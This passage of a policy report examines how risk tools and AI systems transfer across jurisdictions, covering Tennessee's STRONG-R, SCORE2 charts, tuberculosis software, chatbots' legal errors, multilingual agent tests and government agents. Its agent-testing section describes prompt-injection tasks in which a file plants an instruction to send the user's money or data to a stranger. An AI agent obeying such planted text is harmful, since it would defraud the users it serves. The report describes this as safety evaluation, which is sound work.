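Hamilton and colleagues say Tennessee's investment in the tool contributed to a 15% fall in reoffending and a 10% rise in parole releases. Both figures are before-and-after comparisons without a comparison state, so they have the same weakness as Kent's crime figures. The tool may have helped, but other changes in those years, including the pandemic, could have produced the same results.

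### Whether the predicted risks were right

The study compared the versions only by AUC, which doesn't measure calibration. The base rates suggest that any version built on Washington outcomes would have been poorly calibrated.

| New conviction within two years | Washington | Stand-in sample | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any felony | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| Violent | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| Property | 9% | 9% | 5% |
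| Drug | 9% | 9% | 4% |

Suppose the Washington version is well calibrated at home and gives someone a 40% chance of a new felony conviction, which is odds of 0.667. The base-rate odds are 0.333 in Washington and 0.190 in Tennessee. The correction for a different base rate gives:

0.667 × (0.190 ÷ 0.333) = 0.381, or a probability of about 28%

A parole board that read the 40% literally would overestimate the risk by almost half. Correcting every score in this way would leave the AUC unchanged at 0.69 for men and 0.64 for women.

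Although the stand-in sample resembled Tennesseans on all 16 items, it closed only a third of the gap in felony reoffending, lowering the rate from 25% to 22%. Its violent crime rate was close to Tennessee's, but its rate of drug convictions was more than twice as high. Drug convictions depend heavily on what a state's law treats as a felony and on how hard the police look for drug crime, and matching people by age and criminal record can't adjust for either. Probabilities for drug offences taken from the stand-in sample would have been about double what they should have been.

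Fitting a model to local outcomes normally brings its average prediction into line with the local average. Tennessee could not do this until Version 2.0. Before then, it could have compared the reoffending rate at each risk level with the predicted rate as outcomes came in, which takes far fewer cases than recalculating dozens of weights.

### Heart-risk charts with a new base rate

European doctors use charts that estimate a healthy person's chance of a first heart attack or stroke, or of death from cardiovascular disease, in the next ten years. Developers adapted the current charts to different countries by changing only the base rate. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021), by the SCORE2 working group and the ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration, describes the method. The charts replaced an older set based on people recruited before 1986.

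The researchers estimated how much age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol each raise a person's risk, using data on 677,684 people in 13 countries. They used the same weights across Europe. They divided the countries into four regions by their death rates from cardiovascular disease and set the overall level of risk separately for each region, by age and sex. Death rates leave out people who survive a heart attack or stroke, so the researchers scaled the rates up with ratios from records on 10.8 million people.

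A 50-year-old man who smokes, with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and total cholesterol of 5.5 mmol/L, of which 1.3 is HDL, has a ten-year risk of 5.9% in a low-risk country such as France and 14.0% in a very high-risk one such as Romania. For a woman with the same profile, the figures are 4.2% and 13.7%. A Romanian doctor who used the French chart would badly underestimate the risk to both.

This kind of repair works only if each risk factor has about the same effect everywhere. To test that, the researchers applied the model to 1.1 million people in 15 countries. The C-index, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across the groups studied. The lowest national figures, both about 0.67, came from Lithuania and Russia, the only countries in the test from the very high-risk region. The model's weights may not be the cause, because the mix of ages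 in each group also affects the C-index. If the weights are the cause, a new base rate can't help, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients of the same age and sex.

The calibration is also least certain in the very high-risk region. The researchers had no suitable data from there to convert deaths into total cases, so they reused the ratios from the high-risk region. They compared the predicted rates with national registries only in five countries of low or moderate risk. The 5.9% therefore has better support than the 14.0%, although the charts would put the most people forward for treatment in the very high-risk region. About half of men aged 40 to 69 there have an estimated risk above 10%, compared with 3.4% in the low-risk region.

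Still, the method has a practical advantage over Tennessee's because it needs only national statistics on disease and risk factors. A country can update its chart without following thousands of patients for ten years. The method suits heart disease because smoking damages arteries in much the same way everywhere, whereas felony convictions depend on local law, police and prosecutors as well as on the offender. In Tennessee, a new base rate would have corrected the overall level of the scores without restoring any of the lost accuracy in ranking offenders by risk.

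### Local thresholds for tuberculosis software

Health services in many countries use software to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The software scores each image, and people whose images score above a threshold have their sputum tested in a laboratory. A programme can choose its own threshold without changing the model.

No single threshold suits every programme. The Stop TB Partnership, an international coordinating body, warns that a score of 30 from one product does not mean the same chance of tuberculosis as a 30 from another. Accuracy also differs between groups such as older people and those with HIV, and a new version of a product may behave differently from the last. According to the World Health Organization's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, reviewers gave only ranges for accuracy because they could not combine results across products or studies.

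TDR, a tropical disease research programme within the WHO, has published a toolkit for countries to set their own thresholds, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*.

The choice of threshold depends on money as well as medical considerations. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have tuberculosis. A low threshold might find nine of them but also flag 190 people without the disease, or about 22 laboratory tests for each case found. A higher threshold might find seven and flag 63 people without the disease, or 10 tests for each case found. A city with plenty of test kits could reasonably choose the low threshold, while a district short of them might have to accept the higher one.

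To make this choice well, a programme needs to know how many cases lie below its threshold, which it can't learn by testing only the people above it. A full calibration study also tests people with low scores, but it costs more. Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation*, suggest using prevalence surveys, which look for tuberculosis in a sample of the general population instead of among people who come to a clinic.

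A cheaper approach is to start with a reasonable guess and adjust it. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind, developed in Tondo, a district of Manila, where a project had used the software to screen people aged 15 and over since November 2022. Staff choose an initial threshold based on the programme's aims and budget, then change it as results come in. With any method, moving the threshold only trades missed cases against unnecessary tests. If the software ranks a clinic's patients badly, no threshold will work well.

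### The cost of keeping a tool local

Re-fitting in Tennessee required much more than statistical work. Vant4ge set up a group of 35 wardens, clinicians, administrators and front-line staff to check the questions, and wrote software to score eight models at once. Officers needed training and regular checks. They also had to ask more questions than the final models would use, because the developers could not know in advance which answers would predict reoffending in Tennessee. The full assessment has 96 items and takes about 45 minutes. In its correction budget for 2023, the state still listed the tool among the items behind $105 million of cost increases.

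Hamilton and colleagues expect Version 2.0 to need a check every two or three years, and they advise other states not to adopt it unchanged. Even tools that stay where they were built need updating. Minnesota built its own, and in 2021 a researcher found that its weights had to change for it to stay accurate.

Like Tennessee's, Nebraska's prisons began with weights based on Washington offenders, matched to Nebraskans on more than a dozen characteristics, when they started using the STRONG-R in 2016, according to Campagna and O'Connell in *Technical Assistance Provision for Corrections*. In emails obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, the head of the state agency wrote that training had been inconsistent and that errors in how the software coded the severity of some crimes had affected the final scores (EPIC, 2019). Better weights can't make up for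 such coding errors.

In February 2020, Campagna, who had helped develop the STRONG-R, and O'Connell interviewed 14 prison employees about the tool. Many said they used it only superficially. Staff disliked having to enter answers in a system separate from their case files, and some later said that any gain in accuracy was not worth the time. The department responded by limiting the full assessment to people arriving in prison and using a shorter one before release.

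Nebraska has since replaced the STRONG-R with the Ohio Risk Assessment System. Welch (2025), the department's research director, explains in *Risk Assessment Study* that the change saved money and let the department use the same tool in prison and on parole. Welch warns that a tool may lose accuracy if nobody calibrates it for the population being assessed. The report cites studies of Nebraskans for the LS/CMI, which the state's probation service uses, but its evidence for the Ohio tool's accuracy is research by the tool's own developers. When Indiana adopted the community version of the Ohio tool unchanged, however, its AUC fell to 0.59.

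### Problems that re-fitting leaves in place

Re-fitting makes a model better at predicting the recorded outcome, even if the records are biased. Suppose the courts convict offenders from one neighbourhood twice as often as those from another. A model fitted to the convictions will overstate the difference in risk between the two groups if any of its items reflect where people live. It will be perfectly calibrated against the records, and more local data will make the biased estimate more precise. Version 2.0 has separate models for men and women, but Hamilton and colleagues say that researchers still need to examine bias between racial and ethnic groups.

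Re-fitting also cannot make up for missing records, just as it could not restore the allegations that Illinois had to erase. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Performance Audit Report, Department of Correction* (2020) found that the state had no central database of arrests or warrants. Probation officers checked on people by searching paper logs, news reports and free phone apps. The STRONG-R predicts felony convictions, which are probably easier to trace than arrests, so the damage to its outcome data may be small. But if some counties' convictions did not reach the department, re-fitting would make people there look safer than they are.

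An accurate assessment is also of little use without treatment to follow it. In Tennessee, waiting lists for therapy and drug treatment in prison ran into the thousands (Loller and Mattise, 2023, *Audit finds Tennessee prisons severely understaffed, officers worried about safety*). Of the people who finished probation or parole between September 2022 and February 2023, 40% had not completed the programmes that the assessment recommended or the parole board required, or had not seen a social worker for treatment. The tool's needs assessment, meant to match people with services, had also received less attention than the risk score. *A methodological template for the next generation*, a study of 111,731 people assessed with the STRONG-R, calls needs assessments an afterthought in the development of such tools and proposes a redesigned version.

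Small jurisdictions may have too few cases to re-fit an imported model. A county that takes 500 people a year into supervision and has Tennessee's felony reoffending rate of 16% would know of 80 reoffenders from the first year's group after two years. If it measured an imported tool's AUC at 0.70, the margin of error would be about 0.07 either way, as large as the whole loss in AUC for men in Tennessee. The county could not tell whether the tool had lost accuracy, let alone calculate new weights for dozens of items. It could estimate its own base rate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to correct the level of the scores. To correct the ranking, it would have to pool cases with other counties, which helps only if their police and courts work in much the same way.

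## Language models facing local languages and laws, 2023–2026

Tennessee could not re-fit its imported risk tool until it had outcomes for 17,689 people, which took more than three years to collect. A government can start using a general-purpose model without local outcomes. The model's training text already covers many languages and a good deal of law, so staff can adapt it by writing instructions and supplying documents, which makes transfer much easier. But in tests from 2025 and 2026, models often gave rules that were out of date or from another place.

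### Adapting a general-purpose model

The simplest method is a written instruction to the model, which the agency's software places before every question. The instruction might be to answer only under Ohio law and to refer anyone facing eviction to legal aid. The model's weights stay the same, and staff can rewrite the instruction in minutes.

Agencies can also supply local documents through retrieval. Their software splits manuals and laws into short passages, finds those that best match a question, and gives them to the model with the question. Web search does the same with public pages. When a rule changes, staff replace the document. Retrieval fails if the search finds the wrong passage, the document is out of date, or nobody wrote the rule down.

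A model can also use local software, for example to look up a case or run the agency's own benefit calculator. Any figure it gets this way includes any mistakes the software makes. A chatbot connected to Arkansas's home-care formula would have given people the same wrong number of care hours.

None of these methods removes what the model learned in training. The STRONG-R came from Washington State, but a language model's home jurisdiction is harder to name. It is whichever places the training text describes most, and these can vary by subject. Buyers usually can't inspect that text, so researchers infer the bias from the model's answers.

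To advise someone on taxes or complaints, a chatbot first has to work out which country the person means. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that this guess depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. A government can prevent that mistake by naming the jurisdiction in the chatbot's instructions, but this doesn't help if the model has learned little about the place.

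### The case for easier transfer

Many earlier transfers failed because the receiving jurisdiction could not change the tool. Watson for Oncology recommended drugs that Korean insurance did not cover, and foreign hospitals had to wait for its trainers in New York to update it. A hospital using a general-purpose model could supply its own list of covered drugs and correct any errors in it the same day. The program that processed social assistance in Trelleborg could not handle unforeseen exceptions, but a language model can at least consider a letter describing an unusual situation. A county with too few cases to re-fit a risk score can write instructions for a language model as well as a large state can.

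Language models are also easier to validate locally than reoffending scores. Testing a reoffending score takes years because the agency must wait for the outcomes, whereas a question about a filing deadline already has a correct answer. An agency could write 300 questions with correct answers and mark the model's responses within days. If 12% of the responses were wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

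A better model also becomes available to every user at once, so a small country can switch to it without commissioning anything. On this view, the remaining local problems are gaps in knowledge, which documents and better models will gradually fill.

### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care chain in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others did not. The assistant checked the patient's record as the clinician filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible safety problem that the clinician had to look at, but the clinician still made the decision.

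Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. The reviewers worked from written records, so fuller notes could account for part of the improvement. Staff from Penda and OpenAI jointly ran the study.

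Penda had built the assistant around its clinicians' existing routine and encouraged them to use it, which the study team considered necessary for the result. Illinois caseworkers, by contrast, were given child-risk scores but no training. The Penda study had no group using an unadapted assistant, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from adapting it to the clinics. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and a stronger model might do better in the same clinics.

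### Agents in nine languages

Government AI institutes have tested whether models behave as safely in other languages as in English. Their international network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the Singapore-led part of the third test, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used about 1,500 tasks in total across English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

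The agents worked with simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment service. Some tasks were direct requests for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In a few, the user created a risk by accident, for example by asking the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Human reviewers marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

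| Agent | Average pass rate | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger, closed weights) | 46% | 33–57% |
| Model B (smaller, open weights) | 23% | 14–35% |

The two agents together passed about 40% of tasks in English, compared with an average of roughly 35% across all nine languages. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes English as only marginally stronger. English had an advantage with Model A but not with Model B, and it lagged behind other languages in some kinds of task. Model A beat Model B in all nine languages, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language.

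Each agent attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, so any single pass rate has a margin of error of about eight points. Many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues also had trouble translating the tools. Sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the matching software, and the tool failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

The pass rate also combines safety and competence. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request or could not carry it out, and in English about 30% of innocent tasks failed during execution. An agency choosing a model would want separate figures for harm and uncompleted tasks, because it would respond to them differently.

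In the earlier test of ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The agents' best results, for particular combinations of model and risk, were between 60% and 70%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the tests used different models and tasks, but it suggests that a model's good record as a chatbot in a language is weak evidence of how it will behave in that language with access to files and payments.

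### Automated judges

Governments that use one model to grade another's work in many languages may get verdicts that are too lenient. Seah and colleagues had two further models judge the same attempts, and their verdicts differed from the human reviewers' in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient. For example, both treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

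The automated judges disagreed with human reviewers most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose reviewers would pass 40 of 100 attempts in English and 30 of 100 in Telugu. If an automated judge wrongly passes another 15 in English and another 35 in Telugu, its pass rates will be 55% and 65%. A government that relied on it would wrongly conclude that the agent was safer in Telugu. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the reviewers rather than more lenient, so no single correction would work for every language.

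The network kept the models anonymous, so nobody outside it can tell whether later versions have improved on these results, and buyers can't tell which products were tested.

### Whose law the model gives

A model can write fluent Arabic or Australian English and still get the local law wrong. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 100 legal problems from Reddit posts. The researchers removed any sign of where each problem had happened, then set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all late-2024 models, had to name a relevant law and summarise it. Lawyers then looked up the law.

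| Place | Any error in the law or summary | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Minor errors included citing the wrong subsection, so the column of major errors is the better guide to harm. Sydney's rate was nearly double that of Los Angeles. In Sydney, 39% of answers that cited Australia's federal employment act were wrong, as were all 32 that cited the state's tenancy act.

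Curran and colleagues suspect that models make more mistakes about smaller jurisdictions because less text about their laws exists online. They could not check this because the developers don't publish their training data. Another possibility is that California's law is easier to cite. The models drew on 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, because California gathers whole subjects into single codes.

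More recent models have the same weakness in places that the internet covers thinly. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested whether Nemotron-3-Super, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash could identify which article of a data protection law contained a given rule. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's law, the GDPR, and 6.5% to 40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's. In 60% to 77% of the Saudi answers, they cited an article that was wrong, repealed or nonexistent. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, and the Gemini results rest on only 55 answers, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

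### The right number for another state

A model can also give an answer that is correct for a different jurisdiction. Feng (2026) tested for this error in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, using Medicaid income limits, which US states set as percentages of the federal poverty level. In October 2026, Feng reported results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 153 questions, covering the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each model answered every question twice.

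The two models gave the right limits in 48% to 68% of answers for pregnant women and infants, but in only 21% and 28% of answers for parents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit both times on 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 10. For example, GPT gave New York's 405% as the limit for infants in New Mexico.

Feng did not count every answer that matched another state's figure. For example, Claude gave 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's own in 2018. Counting every match would have raised the totals to 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude. Most of the extra matches were also the correct state's old figure, or its current one under a different way of counting. A match can also be a coincidence, because the 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit. Under the strictest check, the totals fell to 15 for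 GPT and 8 for Claude.

So a model can give a state's outdated figures as well as figures from other states. For parents, outdated figures were much more common. The two errors need different remedies, since telling a model which state it serves does not correct an outdated figure. That would not have been enough to prevent the errors with other states' figures either, because Feng named the state in every question.

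A chatbot's error about an eligibility limit matters most when the stated limit is too low. If a state's real limit is 220% and the chatbot gives 200%, a family at 210% may never apply. If the stated limit is too high, an ineligible family may apply and be refused, which at least leaves a record.

Feng gave the models no search tools and had them answer with little or no reasoning, so the test measured recall. People using a chatbot with web search would probably get better answers, and both companies have stronger models than the ones Feng tested. But frontier models show a related weakness when they reason about the law. *CrossLex* (2026) tested models on identical facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. The best models compared the three systems almost perfectly but often attributed a legal conclusion to the wrong one.

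### Searching and asking about food benefits

Retrieval should help with both missing and outdated rules. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, measures how much it helps models answer questions about SNAP food aid. The federal government funds SNAP, but states run it, ten of them through their counties. Vals AI wrote the questions and had SNAP specialists check the marking schemes. It tested each model with and without web search, and with and without the chance to ask the applicant follow-up questions.

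| Model (June 2026 study) | Neither | Web search only | Follow-up questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 41% | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 36% | 59% | 61% |
| GLM 5.1 | 26% | 35% | 53% | 62% |
| Average of models tested | 28% | 33% | 53% | 58% |

Follow-up questions raised the average by 24.5 points and web search by only 4.5, probably because the right answer depends on the household as well as the state, and people leave out details such as who shares their kitchen. The size of the gain from follow-up questions is uncertain, because they and web search each added about seven points in an earlier, now archived version of the test.

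Newer models do better, but not always. By 12 October 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 77%, using both search and follow-up questions and taking about 30 minutes of working time per question. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 67%. An agency that switches to a newer model can't assume it will answer local questions better, so it has to repeat its own test.

The specialists found that models did badly when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, such as how to replace a benefit card or rebook a missed interview. Agencies often don't publish these, so a search often can't find them. Models also tended to score lower on recent changes to immigrants' eligibility. Questions that combined several rules were harder still. If a model applies each of five rules correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

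The median score was nearly the same for county-run states (58%) as for the others (60%), even though county-run states have more local variation. Vals AI suggests that large county-run states such as California and New York make up for their complexity by appearing more often in training text. If so, a small county-run state would have the same complexity but less training text to offset it.

Tools that lawyers pay for have similar gaps. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested legal search products by asking which states help unemployed people start a business while they draw benefits. Lexis+ AI found six of the ten states on the original list and two of those the researchers had added. A legislator using that answer to survey other states' policies would miss several, with no sign that the answer was incomplete.

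### Voting rules in 2026

Voting rules should be relatively easy for chatbots, because officials publish them and journalists often write about them. But results from studies of the 2026 US midterms differed considerably, mainly because the studies used different questions.

The most encouraging figures come from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). The group found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, and none in January and February 2026. That is progress, although the first round covered six states and the second only three. Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions during the second round, and at least 79 of the 402 responses were bare lists of links, which leave little room for factual error. ChatGPT's answers could be correct but still unhelpful. It gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 89% of the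 time and mentioned the state's election website in only 39% of answers.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, used harder questions. In June 2026 they asked six models with web search available 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or wrong, and most of the other unsatisfactory answers left out something a voter needed. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%.

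The researchers then asked the same questions in Spanish. The law was identical, but the share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% to 55%, and outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. Most of the loss came from omissions, such as a missing deadline or an incomplete list of accepted identity documents. All six models did worse in Spanish, by 7 points for GPT-5.5 and by more than 20 for three of the others. The language gap is clearer here than in the agents' test, probably because it is harder to keep answers complete across languages than to keep refusing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked questions containing false claims about elections, the models rejected the claims about 90% of the time in both languages.

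Wrong answers about Arizona and Ohio needed different fixes. Arizona had temporarily shortened the time for voters to fix a signature problem on a mail ballot, from five business days after the election to five calendar days. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline. No model scored above 70% in the state, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard for any of them to find. In Ohio the models scored from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available but the weaker models handled it badly. A better model would help in Ohio, while Arizona needed a clearer official page.

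The wording of a question also affects a chatbot's answer. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identity number, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail explained it. An agency that tests a chatbot with one direct question per rule will overestimate what residents learn from it.

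These figures probably exaggerate the national problem. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes or legal disputes, ran each question once, and reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public products have.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT now uses data on registration deadlines, polling places and other rules from Democracy Works. The nonprofit compiles this data with state and local officials and monitors changes until the election. Both studies collected their answers months earlier, so they are not a fair test of the updated chatbot. The method suits Arizona's problem because someone is responsible for noticing when a deadline changes. To do the same for SNAP, an organisation would first have to get local offices to write down procedures that many have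 never published.

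## The same AI agents in many governments, 2025–2026

By 2026 several governments were using AI agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Many of these agents run on models from two American companies, Google and Anthropic, so governments with very different laws and records now rely on the same software. Official announcements include how many people use the agents, but not how often they make mistakes. The best evidence of how well an agent will work in a new jurisdiction therefore comes from older tools and from tests of the underlying models.

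### What the agents do

Ukraine lets its agent finish some tasks by itself. The country's Diia app and website offer public services to 23 million users. Their assistant, Diia.AI, runs on Google's Gemini and can issue an income certificate in reply to a typed request. In *Diia.AI on mobile*, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (2026) announced that the assistant could also produce residency certificates for adults and children. When someone gets a traffic fine, the assistant sends a notice with a payment link, and the person decides whether to pay. Diia.AI was still in open beta in May 2026.

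These tasks are fairly safe because the facts on a certificate come from a state register, not the model. A gateway also keeps raw personal data away from Gemini, according to the ministry's *A global case study from Google* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and ordered just over 6,000 certificates. That is about three certificates for every 100 users, so most people either wanted only information or gave up.

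Britain's GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude and mostly gives advice. The Government Digital Service added it to the GOV.UK app in March 2026, where it answers questions using official guidance. The programme covers only England and Wales. The service has also piloted an assistant that helps people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and find jobs or training. Anthropic, which worked on the British employment assistant, describes it as an agent that guides people through government processes.

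Maryland is building Claude into several agencies. Anthropic says an assistant will help residents apply for SNAP food aid, Medicaid, cash assistance and WIC, a food programme for young children and their mothers. Other tools will help caseworkers with the more than 150,000 documents the state processes by hand each month. Maryland also leads a group of states in a $1.2 million project to build AI tools that check whether SNAP and Medicaid recipients meet the new work requirements. The Maryland Governor's Office says the other states will be able to deploy these tools, so their developers intend them for transfer from the start.

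Other states also use Google's technology. Michigan's SNAP document reader uses the company's Vertex AI platform, according to Daily Press (2026), and New Hampshire is working with Gemini on unemployment claims, according to Axios. The United Arab Emirates wants agents working in half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years, the Dubai Media Office reports.

People also use their own agents to deal with governments. *RADAR* (2026) cites a survey in which 21% of Australians reported using generative AI to find information about government services. Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients, has tried ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork on two states' online SNAP forms, without submitting any real applications. A state may therefore receive forms filled in by an agent that the state never chose, tested or paid for.

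### Estonia's identity codes for agents

When an agent logs in with its user's password, a government website can't distinguish the agent from the user. Estonia plans to give agents a separate digital identity, or "AI ID code", and Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the plan on 17 June 2026. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) gives examples including an agent that may only view data, one that may prepare a document and one that may spend up to a fixed sum.

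The design relies on a system that Estonians already use. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and state registers, banks and pharmacies file their records under it. The code isn't secret, because using it also requires the owner's ID card or phone and PIN. An accountant can file a company's taxes under her own code, using rights the company has granted her. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that a person would get a linked second code, probably starting with 9, through which any number of agents could act. Each permission would state who granted it, what it covers and when it ends.

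For example, a shopkeeper could let an agent read her sales records and prepare her tax return until 30 April, but not sign it. If the agent tried to open the records in May, the tax board's system would block it.

Public services need a way to check what AI agents are permitted to do. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project on this, running from May 2026 to April 2028. It separates permission to read information, take an action and give a signature, so an agent allowed to read a file isn't automatically allowed to change it.

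Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the plan's register of agent codes could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. In June, Gizmodo noted that the prime minister had not given a start date or explained how the government would enforce the rules. A valid code shows only who authorised the agent, and an authorised agent can still misread the law.

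Other countries may find Estonia's plan hard to copy. Ilves calls it modest because it adds agents to the shared numbers and permissions Estonia already has. American states keep separate benefit accounts, and Americans treat their Social Security numbers as secrets, so a state that adopted only the agent codes would have little to attach them to.

### Which old causes remain

AI agents can handle records in different formats better than older software could. A model can read a scanned payslip from almost any employer, whereas the child-protection software in Illinois could search only what the department had stored. But no agent can find an allegation that was legally erased, or a file that nobody has linked to the right family. Slides published by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) describe state Medicaid systems as fragmented, with staff entering the same data more than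 once.

An agent's summary can also hide these gaps. If it says "no earlier reports", the reader can't tell whether nothing happened or the file is in another county's system. So a general-purpose agent removes much of the format problem but can hide the fact that records are missing. The harm from missing records is well documented in Illinois and Bristol, but the claim that agents will hide the gaps more often than older software did is an inference that hasn't been measured.

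**Legal categories.** Where rules are written down and up to date, an agency can largely solve this problem by giving them to the AI. Anthropic and the nonprofit Code for America have built a SNAP Policy Navigator that draws on federal regulations and selected state manuals. A caseworker can ask it how a change in a client's income affects their benefits and get an answer with sources, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026).

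When the documents don't contain the rule, the model has to rely on its training. In Feng's tests, models sometimes gave one state's income limits for another, even when the question named the state. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to help business owners with local rules, told them in 2024 that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal there. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) uses MyCity to illustrate the danger of leaving evaluation to outsiders.

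A change in the law can also do harm that is harder to notice. According to the NCSL slides, new policies break existing automation. When that happens, staff at least know that the program has stopped, but an agent with last year's manual will keep answering under the old rules.

**Staff roles.** Using an AI agent doesn't remove this cause of failure, because an agency still has to decide who checks the output. Eckerd wanted trained supervisors to read its child-risk scores, but Illinois sent the scores to caseworkers with no training. The same could happen with an agent's draft decisions. One state might give an experienced worker 40 minutes to check each draft and another might give a new clerk five, yet officials in both could truthfully say that a person makes the decision.

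Agents also make it harder to tell when anyone has made a decision. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* notes that responsibility shifts from single decisions to a continuing process, which makes outcomes harder to attribute to one person. Suppose an agent asks an applicant for the wrong document on Monday and closes the file on Friday because nothing has arrived. The applicant's family then gets no money, even though nobody decided to refuse the claim.

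A better model can't supply a missing service, and it may increase demand for it. Tennessee had an accurate risk assessment but long waiting lists for treatment. An agent that finds everyone who qualifies for treatment would make such lists longer.

There is some evidence that AI is already raising demand for government services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders attributed a surge in requests to AI. German social courts reported 55% more cases in 2025, and some largely blamed AI-written claims. The 84 cases don't prove that AI caused the surges or show how common they are. In almost all of them, people used a chatbot to write the text and handled the rest themselves, so agents that complete a whole application could increase demand much more.

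Schmitz and colleagues think that financially attractive services with difficult forms are most exposed to a surge in applications made with AI agents. Governments can quickly introduce fees or require in-person visits, but these measures also keep out people who need the service. A service that coped with demand in its home jurisdiction because its long form deterred applicants may be overwhelmed once AI agents can fill it in.

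### A benefits agent in a second state

In an invented example of how these causes can combine, one state uses an agent to take SNAP applications, and a second state adopts it. A mother with two children applies in the second state. The poverty line for a family of three is about $2,300 a month. The first state accepts families with incomes up to 200% of that, or $4,600, and ignores savings. The second state accepts incomes up to 130%, or $2,990, and also limits savings. Real states differ on both points.

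Officials in the receiving state replace the income limit and load their own policy manual. The agent finds the savings rule in the manual, asks the mother about her savings, which the home version never did, and correctly records that she is under the limit. Older software would have needed a programmer to add that question.

The mother earns $1,350 every two weeks, and October happens to contain three paydays. A small program that came with the agent adds up the month's payslips:

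3 × $1,350 = $4,050, which is above $2,990

The receiving state's manual tells staff to multiply fortnightly pay by 2.15, because an average month has slightly more than two paydays:

2.15 × $1,350 = $2,902.50, which is below $2,990

She qualifies, but the agent marks her as over the limit. It made the same mistake in the home state, but did no harm there because $4,050 was still below the $4,600 limit and staff recalculated income before setting the benefit. The officials were right to change the limit, but under the new one the agent's shortcut led to a wrongful refusal.

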